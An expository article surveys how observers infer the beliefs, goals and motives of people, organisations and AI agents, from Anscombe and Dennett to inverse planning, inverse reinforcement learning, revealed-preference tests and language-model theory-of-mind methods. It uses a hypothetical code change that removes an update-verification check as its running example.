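# Inferring the Motives of Humans, AI Systems and Human-AI Teams

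## What is being inferred when someone infers a motive?

Inferring a motive means working back from what an agent does to what it believes, what it is trying to bring about, and why. Courts do this with defendants, and intelligence analysts do it with foreign governments. Investigators now have to do it with AI systems that act for hours without supervision, and with people who act through such systems. An agent here is anything whose behaviour an outsider can explain by its beliefs and aims, whether a person, an organisation or a machine. The observer is whoever tries to infer those beliefs and aims, which some agents have good reason to hide.

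Suppose an unknown account proposes a code change to a small software project whose program runs on thousands of home computers. The account says in a note that the change will make the program start faster. It does, because it deletes the step that verifies that updates come from the project. Without that step, a stranger could pass off harmful software as an update and run it on every user's machine. The maintainer who reads the change cannot tell whether it came from a person, an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision), or a person using such an agent.

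### Belief, goal, intention and motive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that to believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who fills a basket from a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Both lists ought to match the basket. Thompson's *Intention* (1998) explains that if they don't, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and goals are like the shopper's.

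An intention is a goal together with a commitment to some means of reaching it. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* describes a common model that reduces intentions to certain desires and beliefs, with no separate commitment. Bratman (1987) developed a different theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans and feed into further reasoning about what to do. For example, someone who has decided on a route stops comparing routes and starts working out when to leave.

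A motive, finally, is the reason for which an agent has a goal or acts on it.

In the case of the code change, each of these can vary while the code stays the same. For example, two contributors might both delete the verification step to make start-up faster, because users have complained, but differ in what they believe. One thinks that another part of the program repeats the verification. The other knows that nothing does, and doesn't care. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, described a man similar to the second contributor, whose job is to pump water into a house and who carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and did not count "I was only doing my job" among the answers that mark an intentional poisoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) instead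 classes the poisoning as intentional, although the man neither intended nor desired the harm. So two observers can agree on everything the contributor knew and wanted and still disagree about whether to call the change a deliberate attack.

Goals can also differ when beliefs are the same. Two contributors both know that the deleted step was the only safeguard, and both are working for a fee. One wants access to users' machines. The other has a contract to find out whether the maintainer reads code carefully, and plans to admit this as soon as the change is accepted. Their intentions differ too, since an intention contains a goal, but they share a means (deleting the step) and a motive (the fee).

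Intentions can also differ when the goal is the same. Suppose two contributors want access to users' machines, and both propose removing this particular step. One is committed to getting it removed, while the other is trying any method that might work. After the maintainer rejects the change, the first returns a month later under another name with a subtler version, and the second tries to guess the maintainer's password. An observer who had inferred only the goal would not have known which response to expect.

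Motive can vary even when everything else is fixed. A contributor with a settled plan to break into users' machines may want the users' savings, may be taking revenge on the maintainer for an old insult, or may be obeying an employer. An AI agent may be following instructions from its operator (the person or organisation that set it up), though researchers dispute whether language models have goals at all.

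Anscombe counted "motive" as a wider notion than "intention" because some motives don't point to a future state of affairs. Revenge looks backward, as when a man kills his brother's killer, and other motives, such as friendship, put the action in a certain light. A complete list of what an agent is trying to achieve would leave out both kinds. Some answers to "Why?" give no motive at all, as in Anscombe's example of a person who knocks a cup off a table because something startled them. Similarly, if a faulty editing tool had dropped the verification step from the file, the deletion would have a cause but no motive.

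Lawyers have long argued over the boundary between intention and motive, and Güver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, sorts their theories into two camps. In the first, motives are emotions or character traits that give rise to intentions, so the motive is the "why" of an action and the intention is the "what". In the second, a motive is a further intention, the end for which the agent acted. Güver tests both on the English case of *Inglis*. A man fell out of an ambulance and went into a coma. His mother, distraught despite a hopeful early prognosis, injected him with a lethal dose of heroin. The court convicted her of murder because she had meant to kill him. She wanted to end his suffering, but on the court's reasoning the verdict would have been the same if she had wanted to be rid of her least favourite child. Her act and her intention to kill would also have been the same, yet most people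 would still want to know which motive she had.

Güver proposes that a motive is a "focal desire", the desire whose satisfaction completes what the agent set out to do. On this view, compassion is a desire to relieve suffering, and greed is a desire to amass possessions. This brings the two camps closer together, though it fits revenge less well than mercy. The broader definition, a reason for having a goal or acting on it, can accommodate both.

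An observer can ask "Why?" about each answer in turn. The contributor deleted the step to let false updates through, wanted them let through to run a program on users' machines, and wanted to run the program to empty the users' bank accounts. Each of these goals explains what came before it. Anscombe arranged descriptions of an action in this kind of order, and argued that there is no further "What for?" to ask once the agent has said what makes the thing desirable. Which answer an observer calls the goal and which the motive therefore depends on where the observer starts. Two investigators who report different motives for one attack may have stopped at different points in the same series of answers.

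### What makes an attribution true

Suppose the maintainer concludes that the account wanted access to users' machines. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contrasts two views of what such a claim means, and Dennett wanted to keep part of each. In the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which an outsider makes educated guesses. In the second, it is like having style, and whether someone has it depends partly on what the questioner cares about.

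Dennett's proposal starts from a method of prediction, the intentional stance. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. One can instead predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts, or by assuming that it will do what its makers designed it to do. But for people, and for many animals and machines, the intentional stance is often the only practical method. Dennett claims that any system for which this method yields many reliable predictions really does have beliefs and desires, and that the ones it has are those in the most predictive interpretation.

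This does not mean that everything has motives, because Dennett requires an attribution to give the observer predictive power they lacked before. He noted that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Attributing that belief and desire adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to match. The same test rules out many theories about motive. If the maintainer says only that the account wanted to submit precisely the change that it submitted, the maintainer has treated it like the lectern. "It wants access to users' machines" is a better attribution because it covers changes that nobody has seen yet, including other ways of disabling the same safeguard.

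Realists about mental states think that having a goal takes more than behaving as if one had it. On the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role, meaning that the agent can use it in reasoning and it helps the agent select means to desired ends. Similarly, for an outcome to be an agent's goal, the agent's desire for it, together with the belief that some action would lead to it, must be among the causes of the agent's intention to act. Successful prediction is then good evidence of a goal, but someone who always predicted the agent's behavior correctly could in principle still be mistaken about the goal.

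In practice, the two views seldom lead to different conclusions about a person. They differ over self-deception and contradictory belief, where the intentional stance gives no stable answer. A strong realist insists that the person still has some particular belief, which the method has failed to find, while Dennett held that there is no fact of the matter about exactly what the person believes. Concealment raises a different difficulty. The encyclopedia mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. A realist can say that the belief is in the man's head whatever he does. Anyone who ties belief to behaviour has to appeal to what he would say if the political climate changed, so the relevant pattern includes conduct in situations that may never arise.

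A chess program is a harder case. Dennett wrote that such a program declines to take a knight because it knows that doing so would lead to the loss of its rook and does not want that to happen. This kind of description is useful because a position may allow very many legal moves, and asking what a rational player would want narrows them to perhaps half a dozen. A realist will want to see how the program works. If it searches ahead, represents the lost rook and rejects the move for that reason, it has an internal state that functions roughly as a desire. A program that looks up a stored reply for every possible position could play the identical game without any such state. Dennett's criterion would still grant it the goal, but the realist would not.

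However, the imaginary program would have to be impossibly large, which narrows the gap between the views. Dennett argued that versatile behaviour severely constrains what can be inside a system, because the number of stored responses needed becomes unmanageable as situations grow more varied. He had no serious doubt that people's behaviour falls into patterns of belief and desire. He also thought it likely that the brain contains a matching pattern, something like a language of internal representations, but he insisted that this was a separate empirical hypothesis.

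The realist's requirement is hardest to meet for a company. An observer can often predict what a firm will do by assuming that it wants profit and knows its market, and on Dennett's criterion that is at least a strong reason to credit the firm with goals. A realist has to find something inside the company that plays the causal role, and may find only the beliefs and desires of its managers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes the common-sense response that talk of an organisation's beliefs and desires is a useful fiction, as when someone says that the US Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low. It also gives the objection that people hold organisations, such as tobacco companies, responsible for what they do, which seems to presuppose that organisations literally have such states.

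Which view an investigator holds affects what they should look for. Someone who follows Dennett will check an attribution against further behaviour, preferably in circumstances unlike those already seen. A realist will do that too, but will also want to examine the contributor's private notes or the AI agent's internal workings, and will reject an attribution that had predicted behaviour well if this evidence contradicts it.

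### Whether the agent wants to be understood

How much an action reveals depends on the agent's attitude to being watched. Goal recognition is the branch of computer science that computes which of several possible goals best explains a sequence of observed actions. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) describes three settings that researchers in the field distinguish. In keyhole recognition, the agent does not know or does not care that it is being observed. In intended recognition, the agent knows and helps the observer, usually by saying what it is doing. In obstructed recognition, the agent knows and deliberately hinders the observer.

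Any of the three settings could produce the change to the update check. An AI agent working through a list of slow functions, with no regard for who reads the result, would be in the keyhole setting. A contributor who pointed out the deletion and argued for it would be in the intended setting. One who buried it among four hundred lines of reformatting, under a cheerful note about speed, would be obstructing. Obstruction can involve silence or false clues. False clues do the most damage, because the observer's own method then leads to the wrong conclusion. A setting is adversarial when the agent may gain by leaving the observer with a false picture of its goals.

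Pereira's own methods assume the keyhole setting, but military researchers could not. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) treats recognising an opponent's intent and discovering the opponent's deceptions as separate tasks. Its main example is CADET, a US Army planning program that drew up battle plans that anticipated enemy reactions. Officers who did not know which plans came from the program gave its plans an average grade of 4.2 out of 10, against 4.4 for plans by human staff. But CADET did not reason about deception or concealment. Being good at guessing what a sensible opponent will do does not guarantee noticing that the opponent has staged the evidence.

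An observer usually does not know which setting applies, either. A helpful contributor and a careful attacker would both write a clear and friendly explanation. The setting can also differ between observers of the same act. For example, a hired attacker hides the plan from the maintainer but reports it faithfully to the client.

### Four questions about one act

People who ask for the motive behind an incident often want answers to several questions at once: who acted, what kind of thing acted, what it was trying to do, and why. Each question requires different evidence. If the incident involves a code change, for example, login records and payment trails can help identify who was behind the account. Determining whether a person, an AI agent or some combination did the work requires evidence of how it was done, because even a known programmer may have left the whole job to a machine. The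 code itself is the best evidence of what the change was for, but it may provide almost no evidence of why anyone wanted that.

The answer to one question can still narrow the answers to another. Once the maintainer learns that an AI agent wrote the change, an old grudge becomes a less likely explanation, unless the agent's operator holds it. The maintainer also has a reason to look for the agent's instructions. If a person and an AI agent worked on the change together, "what was it trying to do?" may have a different answer for each of them.

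The maintainer does not need all four answers for every decision. Seeing that the change removes a safeguard is enough to reject it. Barring the contributor permanently requires knowing who it was, since the same person could easily open a new account. To judge whether someone will try again, and how, the maintainer needs to know the goal and preferably the motive, because an auditor on contract will stop when the contract ends, but someone with a grudge may not.

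## How are goals inferred from actions?

An observer who only wants to predict an agent's next action can start by counting its past actions. In fictitious play, a method from the early days of game theory, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing moves in the proportions seen so far. If an opponent has played rock in 60% of rounds, the observer expects rock next with 60% probability. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, treat fictitious play as a classical example of opponent modelling, in which one agent builds a model that predicts another's actions, goals or beliefs from the record of their interaction. The name comes from competitive games such as chess, where a program that knows its opponent's weaknesses can do better than one that prepares for perfect play, but researchers now also use the term for modelling partners.

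Counts are less useful when circumstances change. A maintainer who has seen fifty changes from a contributor knows little about what the contributor would do with the password to the release server, because the record contains no such case. A maintainer who knew that the contributor wanted access to users' machines could predict that they would use the password to get it. Counting also requires the agent's habits to stay fixed and the observer to know which facts the agent responds to. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable when the observer doesn't know those facts. Goal-based methods instead assume that agents tend to choose actions that serve their goals without undue effort or risk.

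### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. The observer first lists the goals that the agent might have and gives each a prior probability, meaning how likely it seemed before the agent did anything. For each goal, the observer works out how a roughly rational agent would pursue it. The observer then compares these predictions with what the agent did, and raises the probability of the goals that predicted it well. This is Bayes' rule:

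P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose an agent at a fork would turn left 80% of the time if it wanted A and 20% of the time if it wanted B, and the two goals seemed equally likely beforehand. After one left turn, the probability of A is 80%. After a second left turn at a similar fork, it is 94%.

Baker and colleagues got the 80% and the 20% from a planning program. In their mazes, the agent received a penalty of 1 for each step, √2 for a diagonal step, and 1 for standing still before it reached its goal. A rational agent would therefore take the shortest path. To allow for mistakes, the model included a number, β, that sets how reliably the agent picks the best move. The agent moves at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best move when β is high.

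The researchers then compared the model with people. Sixteen participants watched short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving towards one of three marked places in a maze. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four paths by one alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

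Baker and colleagues tested three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule that the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards. The table gives each one's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Goal judged midway | Earlier goal judged afterwards | Route predicted from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
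| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most paths the latest move made the goal obvious. Their predictions differed when the latest move fitted both goals, A and B. In some of these mazes, the agent had earlier walked around a wall, whereas an agent heading for B would have gone through a gap in it. Participants then rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

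The maintainer from the earlier example can reason this way. Suppose removing an animated logo would have saved more start-up time than removing the verification step, and taken no more work. The contributor had a better way to increase speed and did not use it, so speed is less likely to have been the goal.

An observer can explain any path perfectly by supposing that the agent wanted to visit each point along it. In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues discouraged this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so that an extra stop has to explain enough of the path to justify adding it. A single small detour is rarely enough, but several detours through one spot from different starting points are much better evidence, as when someone passes the same grocery shop on the way home from the office, the doctor and an off-site meeting. Participants' predictions followed this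 pattern closely.

These results are strong evidence that people reason roughly in this way about simple mazes. However, no single version of the model fit best in all three experiments, and the best value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5. It was lowest in the second experiment, where the researchers had told participants that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which may have led them to expect more erratic behaviour. Participants also knew from the start that the dot had a goal and, in the first two experiments, what the possible goals were. A correlation with human judgement measures how closely the model's judgements match people's, not whether either are correct.

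Some evidence suggests that people do not rely on efficiency alone. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments by Berkovitz (2018) in which people often identified a goal quickly and correctly from motions that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones. This is possibly because the most efficient path to one place may also be an efficient path to its neighbour, whereas an exaggerated swerve rules the neighbour out.

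The same approach can handle goals that concern other agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how an observer infers whether one agent is helping or hindering another. The observer has to solve two planning problems at once, because what counts as helping depends on what the other agent wants.

### Scoring a goal by its detour

Baker and colleagues' method needs the value of every action in every situation for every goal, which becomes impractical outside small worlds. An alternative is to measure how inefficient the agent's actions would be if it had a given goal. Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) used a planning program to find the optimal plans for each candidate goal, and kept a goal only if at least one of those plans contained the observed actions. This removed the need for a library of known plans, but a single wasted step could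 rule out the true goal. Their *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) gave each goal a probability instead of keeping or rejecting it.

The calculation depends on a cost difference, Δ. The observer computes the cost of the best plan that reaches a goal and includes the observed actions, then subtracts the cost of the best plan for that goal overall. Δ is zero if the actions so far lie on a lowest-cost route to the goal. Ramírez and Geffner instead subtracted the cost of the best plan that does not include all the observed actions in order. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), proved that in route-finding the two versions agree except when every lowest-cost route to the goal passes through the observations.

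In a form that Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, adopted, the probability of a goal G after observations O is

P(G | O) ∝ P(G) · exp(−βΔ)

As before, β is the assumed degree of rationality. Suppose someone walks out of a railway station, and the library and the museum are equally likely destinations. The walker's route so far follows a shortest path to the library (Δ = 0) but would add four minutes to a trip to the museum (Δ = 4). With β at 1, the museum's score is exp(−4), or about 0.018, against 1 for the library, so the probability that the walker is going to the library is 98%. With β at 0.2, the museum's score is exp(−0.8), or about 0.45, and that probability is only 69%.

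The walker took the same route in both calculations. Only the observer's assumption about how much the walker minds a detour changed, and the observer can't determine from the route so far which assumption is right. The result also depends on the prior. If the observer had initially thought the museum fifty times as likely as the library, then even with β at 1, the route would raise the library's probability only to 52%. Similarly, a maintainer who believes that nearly all contributors are honest should need a large Δ before suspecting an attack.

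Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on a simulated hacker who might be trying to gain access to servers, vandalise them, steal information or do several of these. The program had to consider 15 possible goals on average. After it had seen a tenth of the hacker's actions, or about two, it always ranked the true goal first, though an average of 1.8 goals shared that rank. After it had seen half the actions, it ranked the true goal alone in first place every time. However, the simulated hacker followed a perfect plan and did not try to hide it.

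The inferred goal also depends on the observer's skill at planning. In another of their tests, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. A program that always found the most efficient plan ranked the true word first, or joint first, in every case. A faster program that used the first plan it found did so only 73% of the time, even when given every action. An observer who does not know the best way to reach a goal will misjudge how well someone's actions fit it, so an agent that plans better than its observer may appear to have a different goal.

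*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) avoids much of this planning by using landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include. The more of a goal's landmarks an agent has reached, the more likely that goal becomes. Some landmarks belong to many goals, so one version of the method gives more weight to those that few goals share. These methods were much faster than earlier ones and often more accurate.

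### When the agent does not look rational

The designer of a goal-recognition system usually picks β in advance. Masters and Sardina showed what can go wrong when the agent then behaves oddly. They imagined an agent that heads straight for one of three goals, then stops making progress and walks in circles. Each lap adds the same amount to Δ for every goal, so the laps cancel out in the simplified formula and the probability of the first goal stays at 98%, however long the agent circles. Ramírez and Geffner's original formula uses a slightly different curve, and with β at 0.1 the probability of the first goal rose with the laps, from 42% to 48%. When the agent zigzagged instead, with β at 1, the original formula gave one goal a probability of 98% and a few steps later gave another more than 99%.

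To fix this, they estimated β from the behaviour itself. For each goal, they divided the lowest cost of any plan by the lowest cost of a plan that includes the observations, and took the highest of these ratios as the agent's score. An agent on an efficient route to any of the goals scores 1, while one whose route is inefficient for every goal scores less. With β set to the square of this score, the probability of the first goal fell from 98% to 58% after one lap. By the agent's tenth visit to the same spot it was 34%, barely more than an even split among three goals. A sudden drop in confidence could also alert an observer to possible deception.

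Many mistakes follow a pattern, but a model that describes rationality with a single number still treats them all as random. A weak chess player may lose a rook because they looked two moves ahead when the danger was three moves away. MIT News reported in 2024 that MIT researchers had built a model of this kind of limited planning, and that it matched measures of chess players' skill and task difficulty. With such a model, the observer can recognise that the player wanted to keep the rook even though the move gave it away.

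Apparent irrationality can also mean that the list of possible goals is missing the actual one. Masters and Sardina gave the example of a cook whose possible goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, and who turns on the oven. Their method would sensibly lower its confidence in all three, but it could not identify cake as the goal, because cake is not on the list.

### Recovering a reward function

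Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function instead of choosing from a list of goals. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as the problem of modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to how much the agent values each outcome, so it can express trade-offs that a list of destinations cannot, such as how many extra minutes a driver will accept to avoid a toll. The observer still has to decide which features of the world the reward may depend on. If the model contains only time, tolls and turns, the observer will miss a driver's wish to pass a friend's house.

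Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent behaves optimally. In each situation, the action it chose must then lead to at least as much total reward as any alternative, which gives a set of inequalities that the unknown reward function has to satisfy. Many functions satisfy them all, including one that assigns zero to everything, so the method needs a further rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell favoured functions that make the chosen actions much better than the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir instead combined prior knowledge with the agent's actions to give a probability distribution over reward functions.

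Real agents are seldom optimal, and the maximum-entropy version that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 allows for this. The observer records averages from the agent's behaviour, such as how many miles a driver travels on motorways. Many ways of assigning probabilities to routes would reproduce those averages, and the method uses the most even one so that it assumes nothing beyond the data. The probability of a route is then proportional to exp(R), where R is the route's total reward. This is the curve from the goal-recognition formula, with reward in place of extra cost.

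For example, suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between two routes that are identical except that one takes four minutes longer, and takes the faster one on 69% of trips. The ratio of 69 to 31 is about 2.2, which is exp(0.8), so the observer infers that each extra minute lowers the driver's reward by 0.2 units. In the walker example the observer had to assume this number, but here the observer can estimate it from many choices. The observer still can't tell whether the driver cares little about time or cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

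An observer can learn to copy an agent without finding its goal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method by which a machine learns to perform almost as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function. They noted that the machine may never recover that function. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a robot to drive well. But an investigator who wants to know what an agent would do in a new situation may be misled, because two reward functions can produce the same driving on familiar roads and different driving elsewhere.

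### Does any stable goal fit?

All of these methods assume that the agent has a goal. Economists can test that assumption using revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show which of the available options they prefer.

Suppose a shopper spends £10 on fruit on each of two days. On the first day, apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and the shopper buys two apples and four oranges. On the second day, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four apples and two oranges. The second basket would have cost only £8 on the first day, so the shopper must have preferred the first basket. But the first basket would have cost only £8 on the second day, so the shopper must have preferred the second. If the shopper prefers more fruit to less, no stable preference can explain both choices.

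Longer records can contain contradictions that run through many purchases. Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, covers all of them. Let p be the prices on a given occasion and x the quantities bought. The purchases are consistent with some stable utility function, under which more is better, exactly when the observer can find a number u and a positive number λ for each occasion such that

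u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t)

for every pair of occasions s and t. Here u_t stands for how satisfying the purchase on occasion t was, and λ_t for how much an extra pound would have been worth then. A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist. If they do, it can use them to construct a utility function that fits every choice.

The test doesn't require a list of goals or a guess about β, but the observer must know the agent's alternatives and their costs. The test also can't detect inconsistent choices unless those costs vary, because if prices stay fixed and only the budget changes, every pattern of spending passes. An observer who can deliberately change the agent's circumstances therefore learns more than one who can only watch.

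*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2020) applies this to a hostile radar. Some radars adapt their signals to whatever they are tracking, and the target wants to know whether a radar does so to maximise something. The target varies its own manoeuvres, which act as prices because they affect how hard it is to track. It then measures how the radar adjusts its waveform or divides its beam among targets, and treats these responses as purchases. If Afriat's inequalities have a solution, the radar behaves as if it were maximising a utility function within its limits, and the solution provides one such function. Measurement errors could make a consistent radar fail the test, so the paper also develops a statistical version and a way of choosing manoeuvres that makes mistakes less likely.

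If the radar passes the test, a stable goal could explain its behaviour, but a radar following a fixed table of responses might pass too. A failure is also ambiguous. The radar's goal may have changed between measurements, it may have been responding to something the target did not measure, or it may have been trying to fail.

### What language models add

All these methods require someone to specify what the agent could have done and the downsides of each option. That is easy for a maze, but very hard for an email exchange or a dispute over a code change. Language models can read such material directly and suggest explanations that nobody listed in advance. Asked about the deleted verification step, for example, a model might suggest that the contributor could be an auditor testing the maintainer.

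Some researchers have built language models into inverse planning. In *AutoToM* (2025), Zhang, Jin and colleagues had a language model read a description of someone's behaviour and propose which beliefs and goals might matter. The language model then estimated how likely each observed action would be under each combination of beliefs and goals, and the program combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer was still too uncertain, the program considered another mental state or earlier events. Across five benchmarks of questions about people's beliefs and goals, AutoToM outperformed existing methods, including large reasoning models that answered the questions directly.

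Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, had a model write several hypotheses about a person's state of mind and reweight them after each new event. This method also produced significantly better answers than the same kinds of models gave without it. Both results suggest that a language model judges people's states of mind better when it has to keep considering rival explanations.

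The benchmarks consist largely of short stories and household scenes with known right answers, and the people in them are mostly not trying to deceive anyone. Replacing the planning program with a language model also makes predictions harder to check. In a maze, an observer can measure the two routes to check the claim that an agent who wanted B would have gone through the gap. But when a language model estimates that an honest contributor would delete a verification step one time in twenty, the estimate is based on what the model has learned about how people behave. It may be inaccurate for an unusual person, and even less accurate for an AI agent.

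## Can actions alone settle what an agent wants?

Suppose someone regularly plays cards with their manager and nearly always loses. They may be trying to win but playing badly, or they may be skillfully losing on purpose to flatter the manager. If both motives would lead to the same mistakes, a record of every hand fits either explanation. Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning usually assume a fairly competent agent, so applying them here would lead to the conclusion that the player wants to lose.

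Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on assumptions of this kind. They divide an agent into a reward function, R, which states what it values, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy, π, which is what the agent does in every situation:

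p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward function. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what the first one is. Observing more of the agent's behavior would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is still possible even if the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen. This is because, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces that policy.

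Without further assumptions, an assistant trying to serve the agent's goals could not rule out falling short of them by at least half the worst possible amount.

### Explanations that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. All three fit the contributor who deleted the step that verifies updates. In the first pair, the contributor values nothing, and the planner is a fixed set of habits that includes deleting this step. In the second, the contributor gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, everything they do carries a penalty of 1, and they always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

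Another pair consists of a sensible explanation and a second one that reverses both the goal and the skill in pursuing it. Suppose the contributor wants access to users' machines and is good at getting it. In the reversed explanation, they want to keep intruders out but reliably choose the action that serves that aim worst. The worst action for keeping intruders out is the best one for gaining access, so both explanations lead to the same deletion.

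The first three pairs resemble Dennett's lectern. An observer can't use them to predict what the agent will do in a new situation without already knowing it, so they don't meet Dennett's demand for added predictive power. The reversed pair meets that demand. An observer who thinks the contributor is a perfectly incompetent protector of users will predict exactly the same next move as one who thinks the contributor is a skilled attacker.

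Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program that contains the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three degenerate pairs, and reversing a sensible pair adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

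A realistic account of a person probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the prices, so a realistic account has to add how much of each price came from bias and how much from taste.

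Program length depends on the programming language, so these results hold only for languages that the observer considers reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments. But the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture. Under any measure of simplicity where a minus sign adds little complexity, the observer is left with two opposite accounts of what the agent wants.

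### One record of choices, three sets of values

The standard noisy-choice model makes the problem easy to calculate. If an agent chooses between two options worth R1 and R2, the odds that it picks option 1 are exp(β(R1 − R2)), where β is its degree of rationality. Suppose it picks option 1 nine times in ten. The odds are then 9 to 1, so

β(R1 − R2) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

As with the driver choosing between two routes, the choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value between the options, not either factor alone. If β is 1, option 1 is worth 2.2 units more than option 2. If β is 0.1, option 1 is worth 22 units more, and the agent is careless. If β is −1, option 2 is worth 2.2 units more, and the agent usually picks the option it likes less.

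An experiment might distinguish between these accounts. Suppose the observer starts charging £10 for option 1, and each pound the agent loses reduces its reward by one unit.

| β | R1 − R2 before the charge | How often the agent picks option 1 after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 77% |
| −1 | −2.2 | more than 99.9% |

The predictions are now very different, but only because the observer assumed that the agent dislikes losing money. If the agent in the last row enjoys losing money as much as most people dislike it, it will pick option 1 only 0.04% of the time, just like the agent in the first row. The charge lets the observer tell a careful agent from a careless one, but the observer must already know something about the agent's values to rule out the reversed agent.

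Researchers usually define their models so that an agent tends to choose what it prefers. For example, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the noisy-choice model with a fixed β greater than zero. They also show that mistakes can be informative. If an agent never makes mistakes, it picks option 1 every time, which reveals only that it prefers option 1. If it occasionally makes mistakes, their frequency also reveals how strong the preference is, since mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula.

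β can also change between sets of demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from people's demonstrations of a task, then requests more demonstrations aimed at what it has learned incorrectly. People attend to different things the second time, so the method gives the two sets separate rationality values but assumes the same underlying reward.

### Radical interpretation

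Philosophers found a similar problem in language. In 1960, W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language unrelated to any known one, whose speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but Quine argued that others, such as "undetached part of a rabbit", could fit everything the speakers say and do if the linguist adjusted the rest of the dictionary to match. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there is never a single correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

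Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs at the same time. If someone says "gavagai" when a hare runs past, the word may apply to hares, or the speaker may have mistaken the hare for a rabbit. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, much as a policy depends on both planner and reward. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, favours the interpretation that by the interpreter's standards makes the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

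Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter more information than a man's actions alone. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including what is happening inside him and how he would behave in other circumstances. Lewis asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, and proposed six principles that connect them. The rationalisation principle requires the interpreter to give Karl beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of charity gives Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, while allowing for mistakes that anyone with his evidence and upbringing might have made.

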